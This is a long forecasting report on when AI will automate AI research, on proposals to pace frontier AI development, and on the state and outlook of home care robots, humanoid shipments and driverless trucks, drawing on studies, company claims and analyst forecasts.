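If progress held steady at twice its old pace, Iris's date would fall just before 2030. For Omar's date to do the same, the pace would have to average nearly five times the old one, so AI would have to keep speeding up its own development by more and more. Measuring the pace more accurately would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how much progress is still needed to reach human-level AI.

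Forecasters should usually move their dates by less than the table does. Many had already assumed that AI would speed up research, so applying the whole factor would count the same effect twice. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while much of the work remaining before human-level AI is open-ended. But the table's shift could also be too small, because it holds the pace constant. Cotra points out that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within about a year. A simpler model by Kwa from February 2026, included in METR's notes, had AI automating 99% of AI research in about 2032, but it predates most of this year's evidence.

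AI now looks more likely than not to be doing nearly all AI research before 2030. Human-level AI across all office work by then is a serious possibility, but only if AI is already close to that level or its success in AI research carries over quickly to other fields. There is much less evidence for either condition than for the automation of AI research.

### If people decide to slow down

Everything so far assumes that companies keep going about as fast as they can. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said that he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and that he also wanted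 mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). These calls are weak evidence that a slowdown will happen, since METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled pace during the same weeks that Amodei was arguing for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If reaching human-level AI took four such models, the waits would add at most eight to twelve months, and probably less, because people and older models could keep working during them. The rule would matter much more if AI-assisted development became very fast. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle to nine months and a one-month cycle to four, and it would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year.

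Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Each pause could last a month or ten years. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies under such limits might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and might spend the delay finding better training methods, so that progress jumps once the limit is lifted.

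A forecast of "2027, barring a slowdown" doesn't include the chance that a slowdown happens. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance by the end of 2029 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 70% of 60% plus 30% of 20%, or 48%. That is below even odds, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Faster progress also probably makes a slowdown more likely, because it frightens people into acting. An unconditional forecast should therefore lower the probability of the earliest dates the most.

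## What can robots do today for someone who needs care?

Robots already keep lonely people company and remind them to take their pills. A few households have a robot that fetches things or does chores, sometimes with a worker controlling it remotely. Robots that lift or turn a person are still mostly in laboratories, except for lifts and similar aids that need a caregiver present.

### Company and reminders

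About 14,500 Hyodol, soft dolls that look like small children, were in use in South Korea by June 2026, according to their maker (Malay Mail, *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness*, 2026). Some people own one, and local governments provide others to older people who live alone. The doll greets its user at the door, sings, gives reminders to eat and take medicine, and can converse using ChatGPT. If the user agrees, it also sends recordings about their sleep, mood and pain to a welfare worker.

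ElliQ, used mainly in the United States, looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It starts conversations unprompted, suggests exercises and places video calls to relatives. Neither machine can pick anything up. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists ElliQ's price as $250 to start and at least $40 a month, although some public agencies, including New York's Office for the Aging, supply it free.

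The evidence that companion robots help is encouraging but thin. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users of a robot doll in rural South Korea, nearly all living alone, for about six months. Their average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. But the study had no control group, and participants also received home care visits and video interviews about their mood. The first survey was in winter and early spring and the second between July and November, so better weather may have improved some people's mood. Those who chatted most with the doll improved most, but people recovering from depression may also become more talkative.

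In a randomized trial in and around Tokyo, Murayama and Takase (2025) gave a small talking robot to about half of 73 lonely older people who lived alone (*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). After four weeks, loneliness had fallen more among those with the robot. However, the robot connected them to human operators or relatives, so some of the benefit may have come from talking to people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found both positive and null results in other studies of companion robots.

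A nurse who recommends Hyodol to her patients told Agence France-Presse that it had eased depression among people living alone. She also worried that families might visit less if they thought a device was looking after their parents.

### Chores and fetching

Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia after a brain injury and lives in New Hampshire with his wife, Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair. Several times a day, a wheeled robot comes to remind him to eat, drink or exercise. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reports that the robot saves Brenda hours of work a day and that she can now leave Brian at home while she buys groceries.

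The robot is a Stretch 4, made by Hello Robot, and costs nearly $30,000. It mostly gives Brian reminders. It can move around to find him, and sensors in the home detect when he enters the bathroom so that it can prompt him to wash. Stretch can also fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw, which is the closest any of these home robots comes to bodily care. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the trial with federal money, so the couple have much more technical support than an ordinary buyer would. In April, when the university demonstrated a robot bringing someone a drink, an engineer was operating it.

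Hospitals have used wheeled delivery robots for years. Diligent Robotics' Moxi carries medicines, samples and supplies between departments so that nurses walk less. Hospital corridors are wide and flat, and staff can help a robot that gets stuck. Homes are harder for robots because they have rugs, pets and objects that people move around.

The best-known humanoid for the home is NEO, made by 1X. It is 168 centimeters tall, weighs only 30 kilograms, has cables instead of stiff metal joints, and wears a washable knitted suit. According to The Robot Report, 1X says that from the first day NEO will be able to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. For chores it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it.

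The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern spent a day with 1X's humanoid robot NEO in 2025. It loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table and folded a sweater, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for all three tasks, according to the Russian technology site Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). In another test, for the podcast *Hard Fork*, the robot lost its balance and couldn't pick something up off the floor. Those tests are a poor guide to how well NEO works now, because 1X has since improved its hands and software. But 1X expected operators to do much of the work at first. The company started production in California in 2026 and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers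 in 2026*.

NEO is a robot for household chores, not caregiving. 1X hopes it will eventually help elderly and disabled people, but eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the company is still working on those uses.

### Turning and lifting people

In February 2025, a humanoid robot called AIREC put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side in a laboratory at Waseda University in Tokyo (Tuoi Tre News, *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population*, 2025). Caregivers do this to change a diaper or prevent bedsores. AIREC weighs 150 kilograms, five times as much as NEO.

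The robot uses cameras to detect how the person is lying and calculates a path for its hands from recordings of skilled caregivers. It also predicts how hard to press on the shoulder and knee. NVIDIA, which supplies the computing hardware, says the researchers began with mannequins and moved on to people. In ABS-CBN's *Aging Japan turns to AI robots to care for older people*, one of AIREC's developers called current robots "premature" for supporting people. Waseda University's goals for 2050 include helping people move between bed and chair, washing them and feeding them.

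In 2009, the Japanese research institute RIKEN showed RIBA, a robot that could pick a person up from a bed, and in 2015 it showed a successor called ROBEAR. Neither led to robots that routinely lift people in nursing homes, so a successful demonstration of AIREC is weak evidence that a service will soon follow.

*Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a humanoid that operates the Hug, a machine that supports a person as they move from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot did some of the task by itself, and a person controlled other parts remotely. Pairing the two machines is sensible because the Hug carries the person's weight and the humanoid only has to steer it. But an employer could also buy the Hug alone and have a caregiver push it, as many Japanese nursing homes already do.

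### How robots learn to use their hands

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into motor commands. Developers often start with a network trained on pictures and text from the internet, which gives it some ability to recognize cups and sinks. They then train it to imitate recordings of movement, which an operator typically makes by steering a robot through the same 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times.

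Such recordings are much scarcer than text. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), most of which people had already written for other reasons. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take about 85,000 years without a break. A thousand robots, each recording eight hours a day, would need more than 250 years to record that many hours. The comparison is rough because an hour of video contains far more information than an hour of reading, although much of it concerns details such as wallpaper and lighting that don't help a robot learn to hold a cup.

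Companies are trying several ways to address the shortage of training data. 1X employees steer NEO through customers' chores, and the company uses these sessions as training data, so the first buyers help pay for the data as well as the robot. Tesla and Figure, two other makers of humanoids, film people doing everyday tasks. Others train robots in simulated homes, where practice is inexpensive but objects don't bend, slip or spill quite as real ones do.

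In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. Its wheeled robots put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, though not on every attempt. Later that year Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak won the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, with a score of 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer models have probably improved on both results.

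In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that more data of this kind won't be enough, because video of someone's hands doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when an object begins to slip. He describes an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped one match, fumbled with others and took about four times as long, although she could see just as well. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

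Operators who train robots by steering them get little or no sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's estimate that robots trained this way are accurate to between one and three centimeters. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, which helps explain why towels appear in so many robot videos.

Brooks also argues from the history of speech and image recognition. Neural networks learned both from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first worked out which parts of a sound or picture to keep, partly through decades of work on telephones and cameras. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording and replaying touch. In September 2025, he concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

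Several readers of the essay disagreed. One recalled that skeptics had also thought a machine couldn't master language without experience of the world, but language models did it from text alone. That reader admitted, though, that no collection of movement data is nearly as large as the internet. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

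Scientific American reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, called the problem "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Huang and Brooks both have a commercial interest in the question. Huang's company makes the chip inside NEO, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids.

Some companies have since moved in the direction Brooks recommends. By July 2026 NEO had new hands that sense touch and control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026) noted in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needed reliable autonomy to do everyday chores. Researchers at MIT have attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that they can record a person's finger movements together with the robot hand's touch readings. Brooks's case against learning from video alone looks strong, but it is much weaker against companies that also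 collect touch data. Those companies still have to collect enough of it, and learning to hold a wineglass doesn't necessarily prepare a robot to hold a person's arm.

### Moving a frail person from bed to chair

To help someone from a bed to a chair, a caregiver sits her up, swings her legs over the side and places her feet flat on the floor. The caregiver takes some of her weight as she stands, turns with her, and lowers her into the chair. Many people need this help several times a day.

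Suppose a woman weighs 60 kilograms and can carry two-thirds of that on her own legs, leaving 20 kilograms for the robot. The robot stands upright with its weight centered over its ankles, its toes reach 15 centimeters in front of them, and it holds her 40 centimeters in front of them. It will tip forward when

load × (40 − 15) = robot's weight × 15

so it can hold at most 60% of its own weight. A robot as light as NEO could hold 18 kilograms, slightly less than she needs, while one as heavy as AIREC could hold 90. If her knees gave way, the robot would suddenly have to support all 60 kilograms.

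A light robot could keep its balance better while lifting a person by leaning back or holding her closer, as human caregivers do, but then it might fall backward if she regained her footing and let go. A hoist is a simpler solution because its legs slide under the bed, so the person hangs between its wheels and can't easily tip it over.

The robot also has to sense what she is doing. Pressure under her arm may mean that she is leaning on the robot or trying to push it away, and the robot should respond differently to each. Older people's skin can tear easily, so a grip firm enough to stop a fall may injure her. When AIREC rolls someone over, the mattress carries nearly all the weight, and the person wouldn't fall far if the robot made a mistake.

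A person who needs help moving between a bed and a chair has to agree to the transfer, and she may change her mind halfway through because something hurts. If she has dementia, she may forget why a machine is holding her. Brian Marquis has to answer yes or no before the robot in New Hampshire starts an exercise video, and if he says no, nothing happens. But if someone says no when she is half standing, a robot can't just stop. It has to lower her to the bed or the chair, whichever is safer. If an operator is controlling the robot, a stranger is also watching her get out of bed. 1X lets owners of its NEO robot blur people and keep operators out of chosen rooms, but an operator could hardly guide a transfer without seeing the person or the bedroom.

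A robot that folds 99% of shirts correctly would be a good product, but at four transfers a day the same success rate would mean about 15 failures a year:

| Transfers that fail | Failures a year | Chance of 30 days without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 15 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.15, or one every seven years | 99% |

If the robot detects a problem before lifting and calls for help, the woman only has to wait, so a robot that does this could fail fairly often and still be safe. But to be 95% confident that a robot drops a person less than once a year, testers would need about 4,400 transfers in a row without a drop. They would also have to include people who differ in weight, strength and mood, because transfers of the same healthy volunteer would prove very little about a frail patient.

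### What happens when a robot falls

A robot heavy enough to support a person can also crush one. According to Brooks, today's walking humanoids have stiff bodies and use powerful motors to keep their balance. If they lose it, their legs can swing with a lot of energy and hit anyone nearby. He advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size humanoid while it is walking, but a caregiver has to work within centimeters of the person being cared for.

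Brooks also warns against judging large robots by small ones. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, and he calculates that its motors need eight times the energy to correct a stumble. If it topples over, it releases about 16 times as much energy, because its weight also falls from twice the height.

1X makes NEO light and soft to reduce the risk of injury. Even so, if it fell over from standing, it would release roughly as much energy as a 12-kilogram suitcase falling two meters. That is far less dangerous than being hit by a 150-kilogram machine, but it could still break an old person's bones. A robot that light would also struggle to hold a person up.

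The makers of Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, accept that people should stay away from it for now, and they keep it in a separate area. Someone apparently from the company commented under Brooks's essay that its motors can now imitate the springiness of human legs, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work near people in industry. Brooks told readers not to count on it. Even if the company meets that date, in autumn 2027, someone who needs help to stand would find it much harder than a trained warehouse worker to step out of the way of a falling robot.

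ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014, covers personal-care robots, including ones that help people move or carry them. To meet it, manufacturers have to identify hazards and reduce the risks. An emergency stop cuts the power to most machines, but a robot that has to balance would then fall over. ISO has therefore been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Those rules won't settle what is safe in a bedroom. A robot that is holding a person during a transfer also must not go limp, even if it can stand without power, because it would drop them.

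In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be close to people until at least 2036 unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanical systems. Wheels remove much of the danger, since a wide, heavy base stays upright when the power fails. Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, but many people who need help getting out of bed can't either. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels, though he notes that even wheeled robots have trouble getting approval to work near people. His prediction doesn't rule out a wheeled caretaker robot before 2036, but he also expects robots' hands to remain far worse than human ones.

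### Nursing homes that already use robots

Japanese nursing homes have used robots long enough for economists to study the effects. The robots include lifting aids (some worn by caregivers), machines that help residents move around, and systems that monitor people in bed. None are humanoid. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes that adopted robots employed more people and had less trouble keeping them, especially homes with monitoring robots. Workers also spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. An earlier analysis by the same economists, summarized in Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, found that homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff, and that the additional staff were all in non-regular jobs.

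Residents seem to have benefited too. Homes with robots used physical restraints less often, and ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night. But the economists also found that homes with robots appeared to be better managed, which could explain both why they bought robots and why their residents were healthier.

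To get around this, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared parts of Japan that subsidize care robots more and less generously. A nursing home's location affects how cheaply it can buy a robot but is unrelated to how good its manager is. This comparison still suggested that robots raised employment and made it easier to keep staff. The method could mislead if regions that subsidize robots also help nursing homes in other ways, but it provides better evidence than the simple comparison.

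The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favorable conclusion after studying a Japanese care home from the inside. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a review of Wright's book, says that every robot he examined there gave the staff more work. Someone had to move the Hug into place before it could move a resident, and several machines could cause traffic jams. Staff also lost some of the joking and gossip that usually go on while they help a resident out of bed.

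The two accounts may both be right. Wright studied one home closely, while the economists, whose strongest results were for monitoring robots, averaged over many. A monitor can save a worker a walk to check on someone who is asleep, whereas a lift protects the worker's back but takes time to fetch. The economists' results also differ by type of robot. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that robots that help residents with daily physical activities were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to move around more with a machine to help.

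## When are humanoid caretakers forecast to go on sale, and how good are the grounds?

1X has taken orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, since October 2025. A robot that does enough housework by itself to justify its price is harder to build, and one that can wash an old person or help them out of bed is much harder. Most published dates are only for sales, so they help little in judging when a humanoid will look after anyone.

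### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021. Tesla had a walking prototype the next year, as Musk had hoped, but the planned sale date has changed repeatedly.

| When Musk gave the date | Target | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met |
| September 2022 | Orders in three to five years, at under $20,000 | No orders disclosed; the five years end in September 2027 |
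| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla, perhaps by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, hopefully in 2026 | Missed |
| Early 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

The last two targets have the same date but different buyers. In March, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Musk was aiming for public sales by the end of 2027. By October, the first deliveries were to go to companies, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). A family hoping to buy an Optimus will probably have to wait until after 2027.

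In April 2024, Musk thought outside sales might be about 20 months away. Thirty months later, the target for first deliveries was still 14 months away. The expected wait had shrunk by only six months, and at that rate Tesla would make its first deliveries in 2032. But two forecasts are weak evidence of a trend, and Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024.

Tesla has installed most of that line in Fremont, California, and designed it to make a million robots a year. Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach full speed. In its third-quarter report, Tesla announced the start of production but gave no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Even if Tesla makes many robots in 2027, customers might not get many, because Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks and collect training data.

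The hands are still the main hardware problem. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) reported that Tesla had scaled back a plan to build 5,000 robots because of trouble with the hands and arms. Musk also wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

### Who has a NEO?

1X says in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it received 10,000 preorders in five days. A preorder requires only a $200 deposit, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. That is 1% of the robot's full price of $20,000, so it is unclear how many of these people will buy one.

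In April 1X told customers that some of them would get a NEO in 2026, as promised, and others later. It said the robots then leaving the factory were going first to its own staff, who would test them at home. There seems to be no public confirmation that any paying customer had received one by early December. 1X could still keep its promise by delivering a few by the end of the year, but that would not show that NEO is useful or that 1X can make it in large numbers. The company says its factories can make up to 10,000 a year and aims for more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

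Customers can also rent NEO for $499 a month for at least six months, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). If a remote operator costs 1X $20 an hour, the whole fee would pay for about 25 hours of help a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X can sell NEO before it works well without an operator, but it would lose money on customers who need a lot of remote help.

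1X may not be the first to reach private homes. SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* (2026), a buyer's guide, reported in June that home robots such as Panther, an 80-kilogram humanoid from UniX AI, had started arriving at people's homes. A buyer's guide is weak evidence of how many have arrived or how well they work.

### Most humanoids are not doing housework

Research firms disagree about how many humanoids makers have delivered. For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026), while the International Data Corporation (IDC) counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid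 robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Their full-year projections are over 50,000 and 60,000, respectively. The firms may define "humanoid" differently.

Few of these robots can have gone to private homes. Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of the shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves at most about 3%, or fewer than 700 robots, for everything else, including homes if Counterpoint counts them separately.

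TechNode's figures show over 70% of shipments going to "industrial and commercial" uses. That category arguably includes robots rented to dance at shopping malls, so these figures may differ less from the others than they first appear to.

Delivered robots may also sit idle. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that at most a few thousand were doing work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, has one of the longest commercial records in the business, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots.

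Forecasters have underestimated shipments, even though Tesla's dates were too early. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) also forecast shipments of 38,000 in 2030. By Omdia's count, makers passed 10,000 in 2025, and if Counterpoint is right they will pass 38,000 in 2026. Humanoids have proved easier to build and sell than to make useful, partly because entertainers and researchers will buy a robot that can't do chores.

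### How banks get to billions of robots

Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, 62% of them in homes. That is nearly 1.9 billion household robots, or about one for every five people. Lichtenberg, summarizing the bank's research, forecasts household humanoids in the 2040s, long after robots for warehouses and factories. Morgan Stanley has forecast about a billion humanoids of all kinds by 2050.

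Analysts usually make forecasts of this size by multiplying a count, such as the number of households or workers, by the share they think will use a robot. Bank of America bases its forecast on worker shortages and falling costs. It estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. It expects makers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, whereas IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives just over 510,000.

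Small changes in the assumptions make a very large difference by 2060. The following table illustrates this, but it is not the bank's own model. It assumes that every robot lasts ten years and that yearly sales grow at a constant rate after 2030.

| Yearly growth in sales after 2030 | Robots in use in 2060, starting from 1.2 million sales | Starting from 510,000 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 billion | 1.2 billion |
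| 18% | 0.9 billion | 0.4 billion |
| 13% | 0.3 billion | 0.1 billion |

Sales would have to grow by about 23% a year for thirty years for the total to get close to 3 billion. At 18%, which would still be extraordinary for so long, the total would be two-thirds lower. Nobody can know today which rate is closer to the truth, and neither is based on whether a robot can safely lift a person.

The bank's short-term forecasts have a mixed record. It predicted 18,000 shipments for 2025, the same as IDC's later count, but its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks much too high. It also cited a Counterpoint projection that by 2027, 72% of humanoid installations would be in warehousing, car making and other manufacturing. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehouses made up only 18% of shipments, according to Counterpoint's own figures.

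Banks have reasons to publish large numbers, since they earn fees when robot companies raise money or list their shares, and their clients are more likely to read about a market worth trillions than about one that may never exist. Research firms have a similar incentive because they sell reports to companies thinking of entering the business. Some of the largest figures are estimates of potential spending, not sales forecasts. RBC Capital Markets' $9 trillion for 2050, for example, is a "total addressable market", the amount customers could spend if everyone who might buy did so. Still, Omdia's low forecast shows that analysts don't always overestimate, at least over a few years.

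### When will a humanoid be useful at home?

Forecast dates for a useful household robot are rarer and mostly informal. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told Buntz that many homes would have a humanoid, "but probably not until 2030". He expects most people to lease one.

Brooks made a more precise prediction in 2018 about a robot that can get around almost any American home, despite steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In August 2026 he thought even those dates might be too optimistic, because he had seen no laboratory demonstration of such a robot. He wrote that the "homes" in company videos are more like film sets, with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. NEO may soon provide a better test. If customers' NEO robots get around ordinary, untidy houses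 without an operator before 2030, Brooks will have been too pessimistic.

In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan to estimate how much of the time people now spend on each of 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated in five and ten years. The experts then saw a summary of everyone's answers, with explanations from people who had given very high or low ones, and 57 of the experts revised at least some of their estimates.

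On average, the experts expected 39% of the time spent on housework and care to be automatable within ten years. The figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care. Grocery shopping came highest, at 59%, and physical childcare lowest, at 21%. The experts disagreed widely, with averages across all the tasks ranging from 9% for the most pessimistic to 72% for the most optimistic.

The answers also varied by country, sex and job. Experts in the UK gave an average of 42%, and those in Japan gave 36%. Men expected more automation than women in the UK, but less in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in senior jobs often do so little housework that they see little demand for machines to do it. That explanation is tentative, because splitting 65 people by country and sex leaves small groups. People in corporate research and development gave 35%, while those in business roles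 such as investment and marketing gave 42%.

The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the period covered by their five-year forecast, an average of 27%, has now ended. Nobody measures the actual figure, and "automation" included any use of AI, so an app that reorders groceries counts. Language models can also plan meals and help children with homework far better than they could in 2021. But robots still can't reliably cook dinner in an ordinary kitchen or put the laundry away, so 27% across all 17 tasks was probably too high. The ten-year forecast could still prove right for shopping and paperwork but wrong for manual tasks.

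If the 28% figure for care is right, a daughter who spends eight hours a day looking after her father would save a little over two hours, perhaps on reminders and arranging appointments. She would still have to be there when he needed the toilet, so the figure doesn't mean that 28% of carers could go home.

### A cheap robot that never touches anyone

On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 112 people gives a 74% chance that a different kind of home robot will be commercially available before 2030. The robot described in the question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000.

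That may well be right, but the robot wouldn't have to be a caretaker, or even a humanoid. Suppose a $15,000 machine with two arms and wheels could learn to wipe a counter, stack cups and fold towels from a few videos its owner showed it. It would appear to meet the description in the question, even if it worked slowly, needed a clear floor and had never touched a person.

Price is hardly an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree already sells its G1 humanoid for $13,500, and NEO's price is only one dollar over the limit. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how well a robot must learn from video and on what counts as "general-purpose". Metaculus users list uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors behind their forecast, and think it makes a yes more likely.

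### Bodily care

Neither 1X nor Tesla seems to have given a date for a humanoid that provides bodily care. The clearest public prediction is still from Brooks, who wrote in January 2018 that before 2028 no single robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as getting in and out of bed, washing and using the toilet.

When Brooks marked the prediction correct in August 2026, he knew of no robot that could do even one of the tasks repeatedly, let alone several. AIREC, for instance, is still a laboratory robot. To prove him wrong, somebody would have to develop, test and deploy a much more capable machine by the end of 2027, which is very unlikely.

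This is another "no earlier than" prediction, so it gives no date for the robot's arrival, but Brooks now thinks the robot is "much, much further away" than 2028. He has also predicted that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. If washing and dressing someone requires such hands, his dates suggest that a robot able to do several kinds of care will come in the 2030s at the earliest.

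Bank of America's analysts expect robots partly because an aging population is creating a shortage of workers. In 2018 Brooks expected the shortage of carers to persuade funders to pay for the necessary research, but he now says he was far too optimistic. His experience is a reason not to assume that a machine will appear because people badly need it. The bank estimates that private investment in humanoids grew from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025. But companies can recover that money sooner by selling to warehouses than to nursing homes, so much of the investment may do little for care.

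### What has to happen after a robot works

Even if a company builds a humanoid that can get people out of bed safely, somebody would still have to accept responsibility for accidents. If the robot drops a woman after a software update, while an operator in another city is helping it, the manufacturer, the operator's employer and the care agency could all blame one another. Insurers will want to know how often such accidents happen before they set a price, but the best data would come from robots already working in homes.

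The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a humanoid for a year. It broke her dishes, and no company would insure it, according to *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026). Nursing homes may get caretaker robots before private homes do, because they already carry liability insurance and a member of staff can be in the room while the robot learns.

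Many people who need bodily care could not pay $20,000 for a robot, so sales would depend partly on public money. Japan's long-term care insurance already helps people rent special beds and lifts, and Medicare in the United States helps pay for some patient lifts. These programs would probably require evidence that a humanoid was safe and saved enough of a carer's time to justify the cost before covering it. Trials with frail people could add years between the first working robot and routine use.

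The people being cared for would also have to agree. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told their experts to consider only what was technically possible, but most of the explanations for low estimates on care were about things like privacy and social acceptance. Some experts mentioned what children might think of being looked after by a machine, but none mentioned what elderly people might think. Some elderly people would probably rather have a robot than a stranger help them use the toilet, while others would not let a robot touch them.

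## How far are driverless trucks from carrying a large share of freight?

Driverless trucks are much further along than humanoid caretakers. Customers already pay Aurora Innovation to haul freight across Texas and into Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Aurora planned to have 200 of these trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has about 3 million tractor-trailers, so if Aurora succeeds, roughly one in 15,000 will be driverless.

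### Ten years of promised dates

In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". In October 2016 a truck from Otto, a startup that Uber had just bought, hauled beer about 120 miles down a Colorado interstate with its driver in the sleeper berth. Uber closed its truck program in 2018. Starsky Robotics ran a truck along nine miles of Florida highway with nobody aboard in 2019, then shut down the next year after failing to raise money. TuSimple sent a truck with an empty cab about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix in December 2021, and left the American market two years later. Waymo paused its truck work in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis.

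These demonstrations were real, but the companies chose the road and the day. The first regular driverless freight service on American highways began nearly six years after Starsky's run.

Aurora's launch date slipped less than most. In 2021, the company planned to launch in late 2023. By November 2022, when it reported its third-quarter results, it was targeting the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022), a date it repeated in July 2024 (Aurora, 2024). It launched between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, about 16 months after its first target.

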